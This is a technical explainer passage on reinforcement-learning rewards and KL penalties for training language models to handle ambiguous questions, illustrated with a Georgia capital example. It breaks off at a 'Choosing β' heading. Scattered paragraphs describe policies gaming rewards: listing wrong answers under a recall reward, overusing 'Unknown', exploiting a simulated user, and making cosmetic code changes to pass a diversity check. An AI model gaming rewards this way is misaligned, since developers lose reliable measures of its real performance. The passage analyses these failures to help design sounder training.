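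Accuracy rose steadily over four passes through the data, and entropy did not collapse. Both models had received instruction tuning before RL. But accepting several answers did not keep every run stable. When Zhang and colleagues started from base models without instruction tuning, entropy collapsed early and validation scores were lower. They fixed this with an entropy bonus whose weight rises when entropy is below a target (0.3 for the 3B model and 0.25 for the 7B model) and drops when entropy is above it.

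### Separate rewards for ambiguous and clear questions

If the training data labels each question as ambiguous or clear, the developer can use a different reward for each kind. In the method that Saparina and Lapata propose, called IntentRL, the policy writes up to five interpretations of a question, each followed by an answer. The reward is recall on ambiguous questions and precision on clear ones:

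$$R_{\text{ambiguous}} = \frac{\text{matched answers}}{\text{answers in the key}} \qquad R_{\text{clear}} = \frac{\text{matched answers}}{\text{answers given}}$$

Each answer the model gives can match only one answer in the key, so writing "Tbilisi" twice does not count as covering two readings. A match can earn partial credit. The reward is based on word overlap for conversational questions, and on whether the two queries return the same result for database queries.

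The recall reward alone would be easy to exploit. A response listing Tbilisi, Atlanta, Savannah and Batumi earns the full reward of 1 on the Georgia question, because wrong answers don't lower the reward. Clear questions penalize this strategy. When asked for the capital of France, a policy that lists Paris and three other cities earns 0.25. The A²Search reward for that response would be much higher, at 0.76.

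The policy's input doesn't include the ambiguity labels, so the mix of training questions affects how readily it lists alternatives. Suppose the policy can't distinguish ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones, and every ambiguous question has two readings, both of which it can answer. If three quarters of the training questions are ambiguous, always giving two answers earns an average reward of 0.875, and always giving one earns 0.625. If only 11% are ambiguous, as in the original training set of Abg-CoQA, two answers earn 0.56 and one earns 0.94.

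The experiments show the same pattern. Abg-CoQA contains conversational questions about a passage. Ambrosia contains requests that the model has to turn into database queries, such as one for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget might apply to both genres or only to thrillers. Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3-4B on each dataset with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, and compared the original mix of questions with their rebalanced one. In the table, full coverage is the share of ambiguous questions for which a response contained every listed answer.

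| Method | Abg-CoQA, full coverage | Abg-CoQA, precision on clear questions | Ambrosia, full coverage | Ambrosia, precision on clear questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompting only | 45.5% | 40.6% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| Supervised training | 20.3% | 70.6% | 58.8% | 74.7% |
| RL, original mix | 15.5% | 82.1% | 9.2% | 81.7% |
| RL, three ambiguous to one clear | 61.0% | 40.7% | 74.1% | 74.7% |

With the original data mix, RL produced a policy that mostly gave one answer, even though the reward was designed for several. Rebalancing the data restored coverage but lowered precision on clear questions. Precision fell by seven points on Ambrosia and by half on Abg-CoQA, to 40.7%, which is about the level of the untrained model. The policy found the right answer to 90.9% of the clear questions in Abg-CoQA, so the low precision means that it typically gave about two answers where one was enough.

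The difference probably comes partly from the reward. Running a database query checks an answer exactly, while word overlap can give partial credit to a wrong answer. Another factor is that the untrained model already tended to give too many answers to ambiguous Abg-CoQA questions. Saparina and Lapata argue that when safety is at stake, giving extra interpretations is better than silently choosing a wrong one. For everyday use, a developer might prefer a ratio between the two they tested.

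The reward doesn't depend on how the interpretations are worded, so three annotators judged whether each interpretation fitted its answer, using 30 ambiguous questions from each dataset. About 90% of their judgments were positive on Abg-CoQA and 92% on Ambrosia, but some interpretations only paraphrased the question. On Abg-CoQA, the policy sometimes wrote that the question was ambiguous and paired this with the answer "Unknown". That answer was correct for some training examples, and the policy had learned to overuse it. This is a mild form of policy collapse, which can lead a policy to give the same safe response across a whole training set.

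Removing the interpretations and asking only for a list of answers barely changed coverage, which was 61.8% on Abg-CoQA and 71.8% on Ambrosia. The interpretations mainly help the reader see which answer belongs to which meaning.

Sampling the untrained model repeatedly was a poor substitute for training. With an ordinary prompt asking for one answer, drawing ten samples instead of one raised full coverage on Abg-CoQA only from 10.6% to 18.7%, and did not raise it on Ambrosia. A model may therefore already produce too narrow a range of answers before RL begins, in which case it has to learn the missing readings from the reward.

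The policy also transferred to new data. Without further training, the Ambrosia model found all the listed answers for 49.1% of the questions in AmbiQT, another database benchmark, compared with 9.1% for the supervised model and 38.2% for a prompted Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed. On the ambiguous questions in closed-book AmbigQA, the method scored an F1 of only 13.6, compared with 11.2 for supervised training. These scores were low because a 4B model without a search tool often lacks the facts to answer a reading it has correctly identified.

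### A fixed number of answers with confidence levels

A third option is to require the same number of answers to every question and have the policy state its confidence in each. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, call this multi-answer RL. The policy gives $K$ answers, $a_1$ to $a_K$, and earns one point for each that is in the answer key, but it earns nothing if any two answers are the same. When $K$ is 1, this is the ordinary reward for a correct answer.

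On the Georgia question with both cities in the key, a policy that must give two answers has to name both cities to earn full reward. If it must give three, it also has to include a wrong one, since a shorter list breaks the required format. The basic reward does not discourage this, because it does not penalize wrong answers. On a question whose only correct answer is Paris, the policy would have to add two wrong cities.

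An extended version makes these extra answers easier to recognise. The policy gives each answer a confidence $q_i$ between 0 and 1, and the reward subtracts the average Brier score:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - c_i)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is in the key and 0 otherwise. The policy earns 2 if it gives Tbilisi and Atlanta a confidence of 1 and Savannah a confidence of 0, but 1.69 if it gives the three answers 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. An application could then hide Savannah by dropping low-confidence answers.

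The confidences can also show how the readings are related. If the answer key always accepts both cities, each should get a confidence of 1. If it lists Tbilisi 60% of the time and Atlanta the other 40%, they should get 0.6 and 0.4.

A correct answer adds a full point to this reward, while the confidence assigned to it changes the Brier term by at most $1/K$. The policy therefore cannot gain by replacing a plausible answer with one that is certain to be wrong and giving the wrong answer a confidence of 0, as it could with the Brier score alone.

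Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers per problem on three kinds of task. In DDXPlus, the model gives plausible diagnoses for a list of symptoms. In a modified version of HotpotQA, it answers questions with one or both of the necessary passages removed. MBPP consists of short programming problems that can be solved in several ways. None of these tasks involves questions with several meanings. The first two are fairly close parallels because information is missing, but the programming problems are clearly specified.

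The table compares multi-answer training without the confidence term to ordinary single-answer RL. To measure coverage, the researchers prompted the single-answer model to give three answers, like the multi-answer model. To measure accuracy, they scored the single-answer model on its usual one answer and the multi-answer model on the first answer in its list.

| Task | Coverage, single-answer training | Coverage, multi-answer training | Accuracy, single-answer training | Accuracy, multi-answer training |
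|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DDXPlus | 0.67 | 0.79 | 50% | 42% |
| Modified HotpotQA | 0.23 | 0.27 | 19% | 19% |
| MBPP | 0.95 | 1.35 | 29% | 49% |

The paper defines coverage as the share of answers in a set that are correct, but the MBPP score is above 1 and must be a count. It is therefore safest to compare figures within a row. In all three rows, training for several answers improved coverage more than prompting alone did.

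The accuracy of the first answer on DDXPlus fell from 50% to 42%. One likely reason is that the reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so the policy isn't trained to put the best one first. A developer who plans to show users only the first answer would need to add a reward for getting that answer right.

Increasing the number of answers also had diminishing returns. On DDXPlus, larger sets contained more correct diagnoses, but the share of answers that were correct fell from 0.78 with two answers to 0.62 with five. Training remained stable at every set size.

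Superficial changes can satisfy the ban on duplicates. For a function that checks whether two numbers have the same number of digits, the paper presents three programs as structurally diverse. The first and third convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in which intermediate value they store. They count as different because the check compares the structure of the code. For the Georgia question, the equivalent would be naming the same city in two ways.

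On DDXPlus, confidence training cut the first answer's expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 0.16 to 0.01. On the modified HotpotQA, the error fell only from 0.38 to 0.31, while a model trained to give one answer with a confidence reached 0.13. The policy's three confidences tended to add up to 1, even though fewer than 30% of its sets contained the right answer. Training penalised totals above 1 on this task, but the policy did not learn to give totals below 1. On an ambiguous question, making the confidences add up to 1 would understate the confidence in two valid answers and make them look like competing guesses.

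### The cost of a clarifying question

Asking which Georgia the user means can lead to a short and correct answer, but a policy that can ask for free has little reason to stop. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* therefore charges for both questions and long answers. A second model plays the user and knows which reading is intended. The reward for a conversation is

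$$R = \text{accuracy} - c \times \text{questions asked} - w \times \text{words in the final answer}$$

Accuracy is the word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 100. Asking a question carries a penalty $c$ of 0, 2 or 20, and each word carries a penalty $w$ of 0.1, 0.7 or 5. The policy's prompt includes both penalties, and the policy can ask at most one question.

Suppose the policy knows both capitals, and half the users mean the country and half mean the state. The answer "Tbilisi" has one word and the list "Tbilisi for the country, Atlanta for the US state" has nine. The average rewards in this illustration are:

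| Cost of a question | Cost per word | Answer "Tbilisi" | List both | Ask, then answer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5 | 45 | 55 | 95 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 49.9 | 99.1 | 79.9 |
| 20 | 5 | 45 | 55 | 75 |

Listing the answers earns more reward than asking a clarifying question if the penalty per word is small and the penalty for asking is not close to zero. Otherwise, asking earns more than listing. If both penalties are large, guessing is the best choice when more than 80% of users mean the country.

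The researchers trained the model with reinforced self-training, not GRPO. For each question, they generated 192 conversations and grouped them by plan, meaning whether the model gave one answer or listed several, and whether it asked a clarifying question first. They found the plan with the highest average reward over all the readings, fine-tuned the model on the best conversations that followed it, and repeated the process three times. Averaging over readings matters because selecting conversations by their individual rewards alone would reinforce lucky guesses, such as answering "Tbilisi" when the user happens to mean the country Georgia.

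The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on 1,776 AmbigQA questions, with two ambiguous questions for every clear one. The table shows average results over all the cost settings.

| Policy | Reward, ambiguous | Asks, ambiguous | Reward, clear | Asks, clear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompting only | −34.5 | 66.8% | −15.0 | 64.8% |
| Always answers directly | 1.3 | 0% | 26.7 | 0% |
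| Always asks, then answers | −9.6 | 100% | 8.9 | 100% |
| Always lists several answers | −46.5 | 0% | −25.4 | 0% |
| Trained | 6.6 | 40.3% | 31.4 | 26.5% |

Before training, the model asked a clarifying question about equally often on ambiguous and clear questions. Afterwards, it asked on 40.3% of the ambiguous ones and 26.5% of the clear ones, so it had partly learned to tell them apart. Always asking and never asking both did worse than the trained model. Always asking also reduced accuracy on clear questions from 35.6 to 31.9, even before any penalty for asking.

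The policy asked a clarifying question on 26.5% of clear questions partly because of how the penalties were set. Asking carried no penalty in a third of the conversations, which gave the policy little reason not to ask. Across clear and ambiguous questions together, it asked about 55% of the time when there was no penalty and 18% when the penalty was 20. The share of responses with several answers fell from 29% to 9% as the penalty on words increased.

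Most of the gain on clear questions came from learning a better answer format. A model fine-tuned only on good direct answers scored 31.0 on these questions, almost the same as the fully trained policy. On ambiguous questions, it scored 3.6 and the fully trained policy scored 6.6, so learning when to ask a clarifying question or list several answers mattered more there.

Asking helped less than in the Georgia illustration because the model often did not know the answer. On ambiguous AmbigQA questions, always asking raised accuracy only from 14.3 to 16.3. It raised accuracy from 52.3 to 62.7 on PACIFIC, the paper's other dataset, which gives the model a financial document and table that contain the answer. The trained policy asked for clarification on 42.9% of PACIFIC's ambiguous questions and 20.6% of its clear ones. A penalty for asking that is sensible for a model with a document or a search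 tool may therefore discourage nearly all clarifying questions from a model without one.

The policy could also earn reward for an unhelpful response if the simulated user answered from its own knowledge. The researchers told the simulated user not to do this, and discarded conversations in which more than half the words in the simulated user's final answer were missing from the policy's response. A developer using this kind of reward needs a similar check, and must also ensure that the simulated user reveals the intended reading only when the policy asks about it.

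As with IntentRL, the mix of training questions can make responding the same way every time the most rewarded policy. Suppose asking a clarifying question adds 50 points of accuracy on ambiguous questions and none on clear ones, and carries a 20-point penalty. A policy that cannot tell the two apart earns the most reward by always asking if more than 40% of the training questions are ambiguous, and by never asking if fewer are. A larger penalty would stop it from always asking, but would also stop useful questions. Adding clear questions to the training set would shift the balance too, but the policy would still need a way to recognise which questions are ambiguous.

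The trained policy adjusted to penalties better on average than on individual questions. The researchers identified cases where a change in penalty should have changed whether the policy asked or gave several answers. When the penalty for asking a clarifying question rose from 0 to 20, the policy made 45% of these changes. When the penalty per word rose from 0.1 to 5, it made only 9%. The paper attributes this gap to the starting model, which produced better examples of clarifying questions than of lists.

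## Setting a KL penalty, and what it preserves

Whichever reward a developer chooses, training can push the policy further than intended. A KL penalty limits this by reducing the reward as the policy moves away from the reference model. The penalty preserves what the reference model already does, whether or not that is useful. On the Georgia question, it helps preserve the wrong answers as well as Atlanta.

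### How the penalty measures drift

KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, it is

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The sum is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Training with the penalty maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence:

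$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose the reference model is the illustrative starting policy, with probabilities of 0.5 for Tbilisi, 0.3 for Atlanta and 0.2 for a wrong answer. A narrowed policy with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a KL divergence of 0.60 from the reference. The penalty is 0.06 at β = 0.1 and 0.0006 at β = 0.001. Under the Tbilisi-only key, narrowing raises the average reward by 0.48, so neither penalty outweighs the gain.

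Even a policy that drops Atlanta altogether and always answers Tbilisi has a divergence of only log 2, or 0.69. With the two distributions swapped, the divergence $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ is 1.28 for the narrowed policy, and it grows without limit as the probability of Atlanta approaches zero. Most papers call the usual penalty "reverse KL" and the swapped version "forward KL", but some use the names the other way round. The terms "standard penalty" and "swapped penalty" avoid this confusion.

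A developer may be using the swapped penalty without knowing it. GRPO software often estimates the divergence at each sampled token as $\rho - \log\rho - 1$, where $\rho$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. On responses sampled from the current policy, this estimate averages to the standard divergence. But if the software differentiates the estimate directly, the average gradient is the gradient of the swapped divergence. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) mentions GRPO as a method that may have applied the swapped penalty by accident.

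### The best policy under the penalty

The standard penalty has a known optimum. Rearranging the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. $Z$ does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. To find the best policy, a developer multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results.

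The table gives the best policy for the Georgia question under three answer keys. Each cell lists the probabilities of Tbilisi, Atlanta and a wrong answer, in that order. In the middle column, the key lists Tbilisi 60% of the time and Atlanta 40%, so the two answers earn average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4.

| β | Both cities in key | 60/40 key | Only Tbilisi in key |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.572 / 0.343 / 0.084 | 0.585 / 0.287 / 0.128 | 0.731 / 0.161 / 0.108 |
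| 0.3 | 0.619 / 0.372 / 0.009 | 0.734 / 0.226 / 0.040 | 0.966 / 0.021 / 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 0.625 / 0.375 / 0.000 | 0.924 / 0.075 / 0.001 | 1.000 / 0.000 / 0.000 |

If the answer key accepts both cities, their probabilities keep the original 5:3 ratio at every β. Lowering β makes wrong answers less likely.

Under the 60/40 key, the same change also lowers Atlanta's probability. At β = 1, Atlanta keeps most of its probability, but 13% of answers are wrong. At β = 0.1, almost no answers are wrong, but Atlanta falls to 7.5%. Because β affects both, a developer cannot use it to remove the errors and keep the second reading. Under the Tbilisi-only key, Atlanta gets the same reward as Savannah, so the ratio of Atlanta to wrong answers stays at 3:2 at every β.

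A large β also limits learning on hard questions. At β = 0.3, the best policy answers the Georgia question correctly 99% of the time if the key lists both cities. But on a question that the reference model gets right 2% of the time, it is right only 36% of the time.

In GRPO, the reward has more weight than in these figures, because the algorithm divides it by its standard deviation within the group but usually doesn't rescale the penalty. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. At a standard deviation of 0.4, a β of 0.1 has the same effect as a β of 0.04 without the division.

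### Rewards learned from people who disagree

Many developers have no answer key, so they train a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. The usual method, called Bradley–Terry, sets the difference between two rewards to the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one response to the other. If 60% of raters prefer Tbilisi to Atlanta, the difference is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

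Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what the KL penalty does with such a reward. If a share $p$ of raters prefers a response, its probability under the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. At β = 0.1, each share is raised to the tenth power. If the reference model gives the two cities equal probability, a 60/40 split among raters becomes about 98/2 in the policy. If the reference model has the 5:3 ratio of the Georgia policy, the same split becomes 99/1. In the paper's example, an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. The same formula applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the preferences without a separate reward model.

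At β = 1 and with an even reference model, the policy would match the raters' 60/40 split. Slocum and colleagues put typical values between 0.01 and 0.1, well below that. Raising β to 1 would also tie the policy much more closely to the reference model, so they split the penalty into two parts. One part, weighted by α, rewards entropy. The other, weighted by β, charges for responses that the reference model finds unlikely. The best policy is then proportional to

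$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$$

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the Georgia policy would split its correct answers about 61/39, close to the raters' preferences. If raters also preferred Tbilisi to a wrong answer 99% of the time, wrong answers would make up less than 1% of responses.

That calculation hides a problem by treating all wrong answers as one outcome. Raising the reference probabilities to the power 0.1 makes them much more even. A garbled string with a reference probability of one in a million gets a weight of 0.25 before the reward applies, and there are many such strings. The reward model then has to give all of them low scores. Slocum and colleagues found that quality declined at large values of α and that intermediate settings worked best.

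The method was tested by training Mistral-7B, an open model, on a public set of human preferences. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model kept using the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. Setting α to twice β gave more varied stories. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 also added variety but produced many more non-words.

The experiment used general chat data, so extending its result to ambiguous questions is an inference. Raters can also disagree because some of them made mistakes. They disagreed on 37% of this dataset, and Slocum and colleagues say much of the variation is probably noise. In that case, exaggerating the majority view helps filter out errors. Matching the raters' split makes sense only after someone has checked that the minority read the question differently.

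### Whether a penalised policy can collapse

Researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that it does, because the optimum multiplies each reference probability by a positive number, so any response the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. The proof is correct, but that probability can be very small. Under the 60/40 key at β = 0.01, the best policy answers Atlanta about once in a billion attempts.

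*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a stronger argument for the penalty when rewards are either 0 or 1. Without a penalty, all policies that make no mistakes earn the same reward. Adding one makes the best policy approach a single distribution as β falls towards zero, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. This is the reference model with incorrect responses removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. Of all the policies that make no mistakes, it has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. For the Georgia question with both cities in the key, the filtered model answers Tbilisi with probability 0.625 and Atlanta with probability 0.375.

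GX-Chen and colleagues use the same formula for the optimum but reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They object that the penalty never makes a rare correct answer more common relative to a frequent one. Suppose the reference model answers Tbilisi 79% of the time, Atlanta 1% of the time, and gives a wrong answer the other 20%. The filtered model answers Tbilisi 98.75% of the time and Atlanta 1.25%. By Dymetman's argument, this is a success, because the balance between the correct answers has not changed. It is a collapse by GX-Chen and colleagues' standard, which requires every high-reward response to have a high probability.

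The two papers therefore agree on the mathematics but differ on the goal. In practice, a KL penalty can only protect readings that the reference model already gives reasonably often, so a developer cannot use it to restore readings that the reference model has mostly stopped giving.

GX-Chen and colleagues also show how sensitive the optimum is to small differences in reward. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and β = 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the one with the higher reward more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. On an ambiguous question, a difference that large could come from something trivial, such as a format bonus or partial credit for shared words.

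### When training misses the optimum

Dymetman explains why training might not reach the optimum. The formula assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. A real model may be unable to represent the filtered model, in which case training produces a different distribution.

Suppose only two policies were possible for the Georgia question. One answers Tbilisi with probability 0.58, Atlanta with probability 0.35 and a wrong answer with probability 0.07. The other has narrowed to 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. Because the answer key accepts both cities, the narrowed policy earns 0.05 more in reward, but its divergence from the reference model is 0.43 higher. It therefore has the better overall score whenever β is below about 0.12, even though it is only slightly more accurate and rarely answers Atlanta.

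Dymetman showed this with a toy model that generates sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, which is true of nine of the 27 possible sequences. The model generates each symbol based only on the one before it, so it cannot check the last symbol against the first. Initially, about 35% of its sequences were correct.

| β | Entropy | Most common sequences |
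|---:|---:|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0, so the policy at β = 0.1 had lost nearly all of the variety it was supposed to keep. Dymetman points out that the same toy model could have come much closer to the filtered model. But the closest version by one measure was correct only 39% of the time. The toy model could not be both varied and accurate, and training with a small β made it accurate but less varied.

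It is unclear how much this matters for the Georgia question. A language model can easily represent a 5:3 split between two city names, because it only has to set the probabilities of a few words. The limitation is more relevant to long responses, where many choices have to fit together. Dymetman describes the argument as a qualitative prediction and not a formal guarantee.

A second result is more worrying for short answers. When Dymetman gave the toy model enough memory to represent the filtered model exactly, the policy still collapsed when trained from the starting model at small values of β. This happened because early updates pushed strongly towards accuracy and left the policy stuck near a single sequence. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

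GX-Chen and colleagues saw something similar in a language model. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer, 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With an ordinary KL penalty and β between 0.001 and 0.03, all but one run ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model already preferred.

The task closely resembles a two-city answer key, although the question has only one meaning. According to the formula for the optimum, every run should keep the original ratio between the two numbers. A strong initial preference for 1 could therefore explain the runs that ended on 1, but not the minority that ended on 2. Those runs must have drifted during training. Sinha and colleagues describe this kind of drift with an equation for training without a penalty, and they argue that a KL penalty merely opposes it and needs careful tuning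 to succeed.

### Paying more for rare correct answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward so that the optimum gives all good responses the same probability. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks the good response that the reference model finds most likely, $z$, and replaces the reward of every good response $y$ with

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\left(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right)$$

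A response counts as good if its reward reaches a threshold. On the Georgia question, when the answer key includes both cities, Tbilisi keeps its reward of 1 and Atlanta gets an extra β × log(5/3). At β = 0.1, this bonus is about 0.05, and it changes the best policy from a 5:3 split to an even one. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many of the MARA runs produced the two numbers almost equally often and still learned the format.

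Combining MARA with GRPO requires care because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can turn a finely calculated bonus into a strong push towards the responses that receive it. Suppose a group contains five Tbilisi responses with a reward of 1 and three Atlanta responses with a reward of 1.05. After the division, the advantages are −0.77 and +1.29, and they would be the same if the bonus were a hundred times smaller. For their chat experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues used an RLOO-style method, which leaves out the division.

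MARA also equalises the probabilities of whole responses, not of readings. If the policy has ten ways of phrasing Tbilisi and two of phrasing Atlanta, giving all twelve the same probability means answering Tbilisi 83% of the time. Producing more distinct responses can also fail to produce larger differences between them. On one drug-design task, MARA found more distinct high-scoring molecules than a standard method (6,834 compared with 6,569), but they were no more varied by a measure of larger structural differences (59 compared with 67). To preserve different readings, a developer would have to group responses by answer and use the reference model's total probability for each group.

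The evidence from open-ended chat is positive but uncertain. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on user prompts and counted how many meaningfully different responses it gave. The average was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO and 4.14 after MARA with the standard penalty. The standard errors were about 0.24, so these differences could easily be due to chance. MARA with the swapped penalty averaged 4.62 and also had the highest reward from a separate reward model.

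None of this helps if the answer key is incomplete. When the key lists only Tbilisi, Atlanta falls below the threshold and gets no bonus.

### Why the penalty is cheap to pay

A response that reasons before answering may contain hundreds of tokens, but only a few of them state the answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* argues that changing the answer therefore adds less KL penalty than changing any other part of the response. The penalty is summed over all the tokens, so rewriting the reasoning adds to it at every changed token, while changing the answer adds to it only at the few tokens at the end.

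Suppose the reasoning is 200 tokens long and each token shifts enough to add 0.05 to the divergence, for a total of 10. Switching the answer entirely to Tbilisi adds at most 0.69. At β = 0.005, the value used in the paper's experiments, the penalty is 0.05 for the new reasoning and less than 0.004 for the new answer. If the reward depends only on the answer, the policy can earn the full reward with almost no penalty.

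The paper presents this as a lemma about majority-vote rewards, though the argument compares relative penalties and gives no exact threshold. It also applies when an answer key lists one reading. The policy may choose a reading before it answers, for instance by writing "the country of Georgia" in its reasoning, but that choice also takes only a few tokens.

The proposed remedy, OM-GRPO, ignores the answer tokens when it updates the model, so training can raise the reward only by changing the reasoning. The paper combines this with a reward based on how common each answer is. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3% across nine benchmarks with the basic form of this method, 41.4% with majority voting at its best checkpoint, and 43.9% with true answers. On the Georgia question, OM-GRPO would prevent direct pressure on the word "Tbilisi" but not on the phrase "the country of Georgia", so the policy could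 still narrow.

### How the penalty's pull can fade

The penalty can also lose its force as the policy moves away. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* derives this for a policy that chooses between answering and abstaining. If $a$ is the probability of answering and $v$ is the corresponding logit, with $v_0$ as its value in the reference model, the penalty pulls the logit back with a force proportional to

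$$a(1-a)(v_0 - v)$$

The distance $v_0 - v$ grows as the policy drifts, but $a(1-a)$ shrinks much faster. If the reference model answers 90% of the time, the pull is 0.55 when the policy answers half the time, 0.07 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts.

The reward gradient contains the same factor, so it weakens along with the KL penalty's gradient. A policy that always abstains therefore has almost no gradient to move it away from abstaining.

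Abstaining on everything can also score better than the reference model, even after the KL penalty. If the reference model answers 90% of the time, a policy that never answers has a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3. In the earlier example of a half-ambiguous training set, answering every question lost 0.24 per question, so a policy that answered 90% of the time would lose about 0.21. Total abstention then scores better than the reference model whenever β is below 0.21/2.3, or about 0.09. Che and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.001 and 0.05.

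Their measurements support the theory. In the collapsed 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reward gradient was zero and the penalty gradient was below $2 \times 10^{-10}$. In the control run that did not collapse, the reward gradient was 108 at the same step. In simulations, the average reward followed almost the same curve when β varied by a factor of 100, so a stronger penalty within that range would not have helped.

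The penalty loses force in the same way when the policy narrows. Suppose the key lists both cities, β is 0.01, and the probability of Atlanta has fallen to 0.001, with Tbilisi at 0.999. The best policy would still give Atlanta a probability of 0.375. But the penalty moves the log ratio of the two probabilities back towards Atlanta by only 0.00013 per unit of training time, about 300 times more slowly than the log ratio drifted towards Tbilisi at the start. The penalty is therefore far better at preventing narrowing than at reversing it.

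### Other ways to anchor the policy

The swapped penalty does not weaken in this way, because it grows without limit as a response's probability approaches zero. GX-Chen and colleagues show that it also has a different optimum, in which each response $y$ has probability $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$. $\Lambda$ is a number larger than any reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. The table compares the two penalties on the Georgia question with the 60/40 key, listing Tbilisi, Atlanta and wrong answers in that order.

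| β | Standard penalty | Swapped penalty |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.924 / 0.075 / 0.001 | 0.854 / 0.116 / 0.030 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 / 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.982 / 0.015 / 0.003 |

As β decreases, Atlanta's probability under the swapped penalty falls roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially. Che and colleagues find the same for abstention, where the swapped penalty would keep the answer rate from falling below a level proportional to β. But the swapped penalty also preserves some probability on wrong answers. If both cities earn the same reward, it keeps their 5:3 ratio, as the standard penalty does.

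Matching a target distribution is a more direct approach. Dymetman suggests using the filtered model, $p_*$, as the target and minimising $\text{KL}(p_*\,\|\,\pi)$. On the Georgia question, a policy that makes no errors but splits its answers 98/2 between the cities has a divergence of 0.82 from this target, while the untrained policy, which is wrong 20% of the time, has a divergence of only 0.22. This measure penalises a missing reading much more than errors, which explains why the toy model that did best on it was right only 39% of the time.

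Dymetman reports that a related method, α-DPG, lets the developer choose a point between the filtered-model measure and the standard one. In experiments by Kruszewski, Dymetman and colleagues, settings closer to the filtered-model measure gave more varied solutions but somewhat lower precision. A simpler approximation is to train on sampled responses that earned a high reward, since ordinary supervised learning minimises the same kind of divergence.

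Another approach is to protect only the policy's support, meaning the set of responses it can still realistically produce. *Anchored Policy Optimization* proposes this for mathematics training, to counter what it calls Recursive Space Contraction, in which rewards for correct answers make the policy concentrate on one strategy and penalties for mistakes strengthen whichever strategy is already dominant. Once training has suppressed a valid strategy, the policy is unlikely to recover it, because groups seldom contain a response that has become so rare. Recovery is still possible in principle, although the paper describes it as impossible.

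Protecting support still lets the policy change the balance between readings. For example, a rule that acted only when Atlanta fell below 5% would allow Tbilisi to rise to 95%. That may be enough for a system that samples several responses and shows the user all the distinct answers, but it would do little for a user who sees a single response. The rule would also have to take the reward into account, because the reference model's support includes wrong answers such as Savannah and Batumi.

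The penalty serves a different purpose when it is combined with inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the probability of its outcome. Sinha and colleagues say that the scaling prevents the collapse and the penalty only sets how close the policy stays to the reference model. With both cities in the answer key and β = 1, the combined method would settle at probabilities of about 0.52 for Tbilisi, 0.44 for Atlanta and 0.03 for wrong answers. With the penalty alone, they would be about 0.57, 0.34 and 0.08. At the same β, adding the scaling gives a more even balance between the cities and fewer errors.

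### Choosing β

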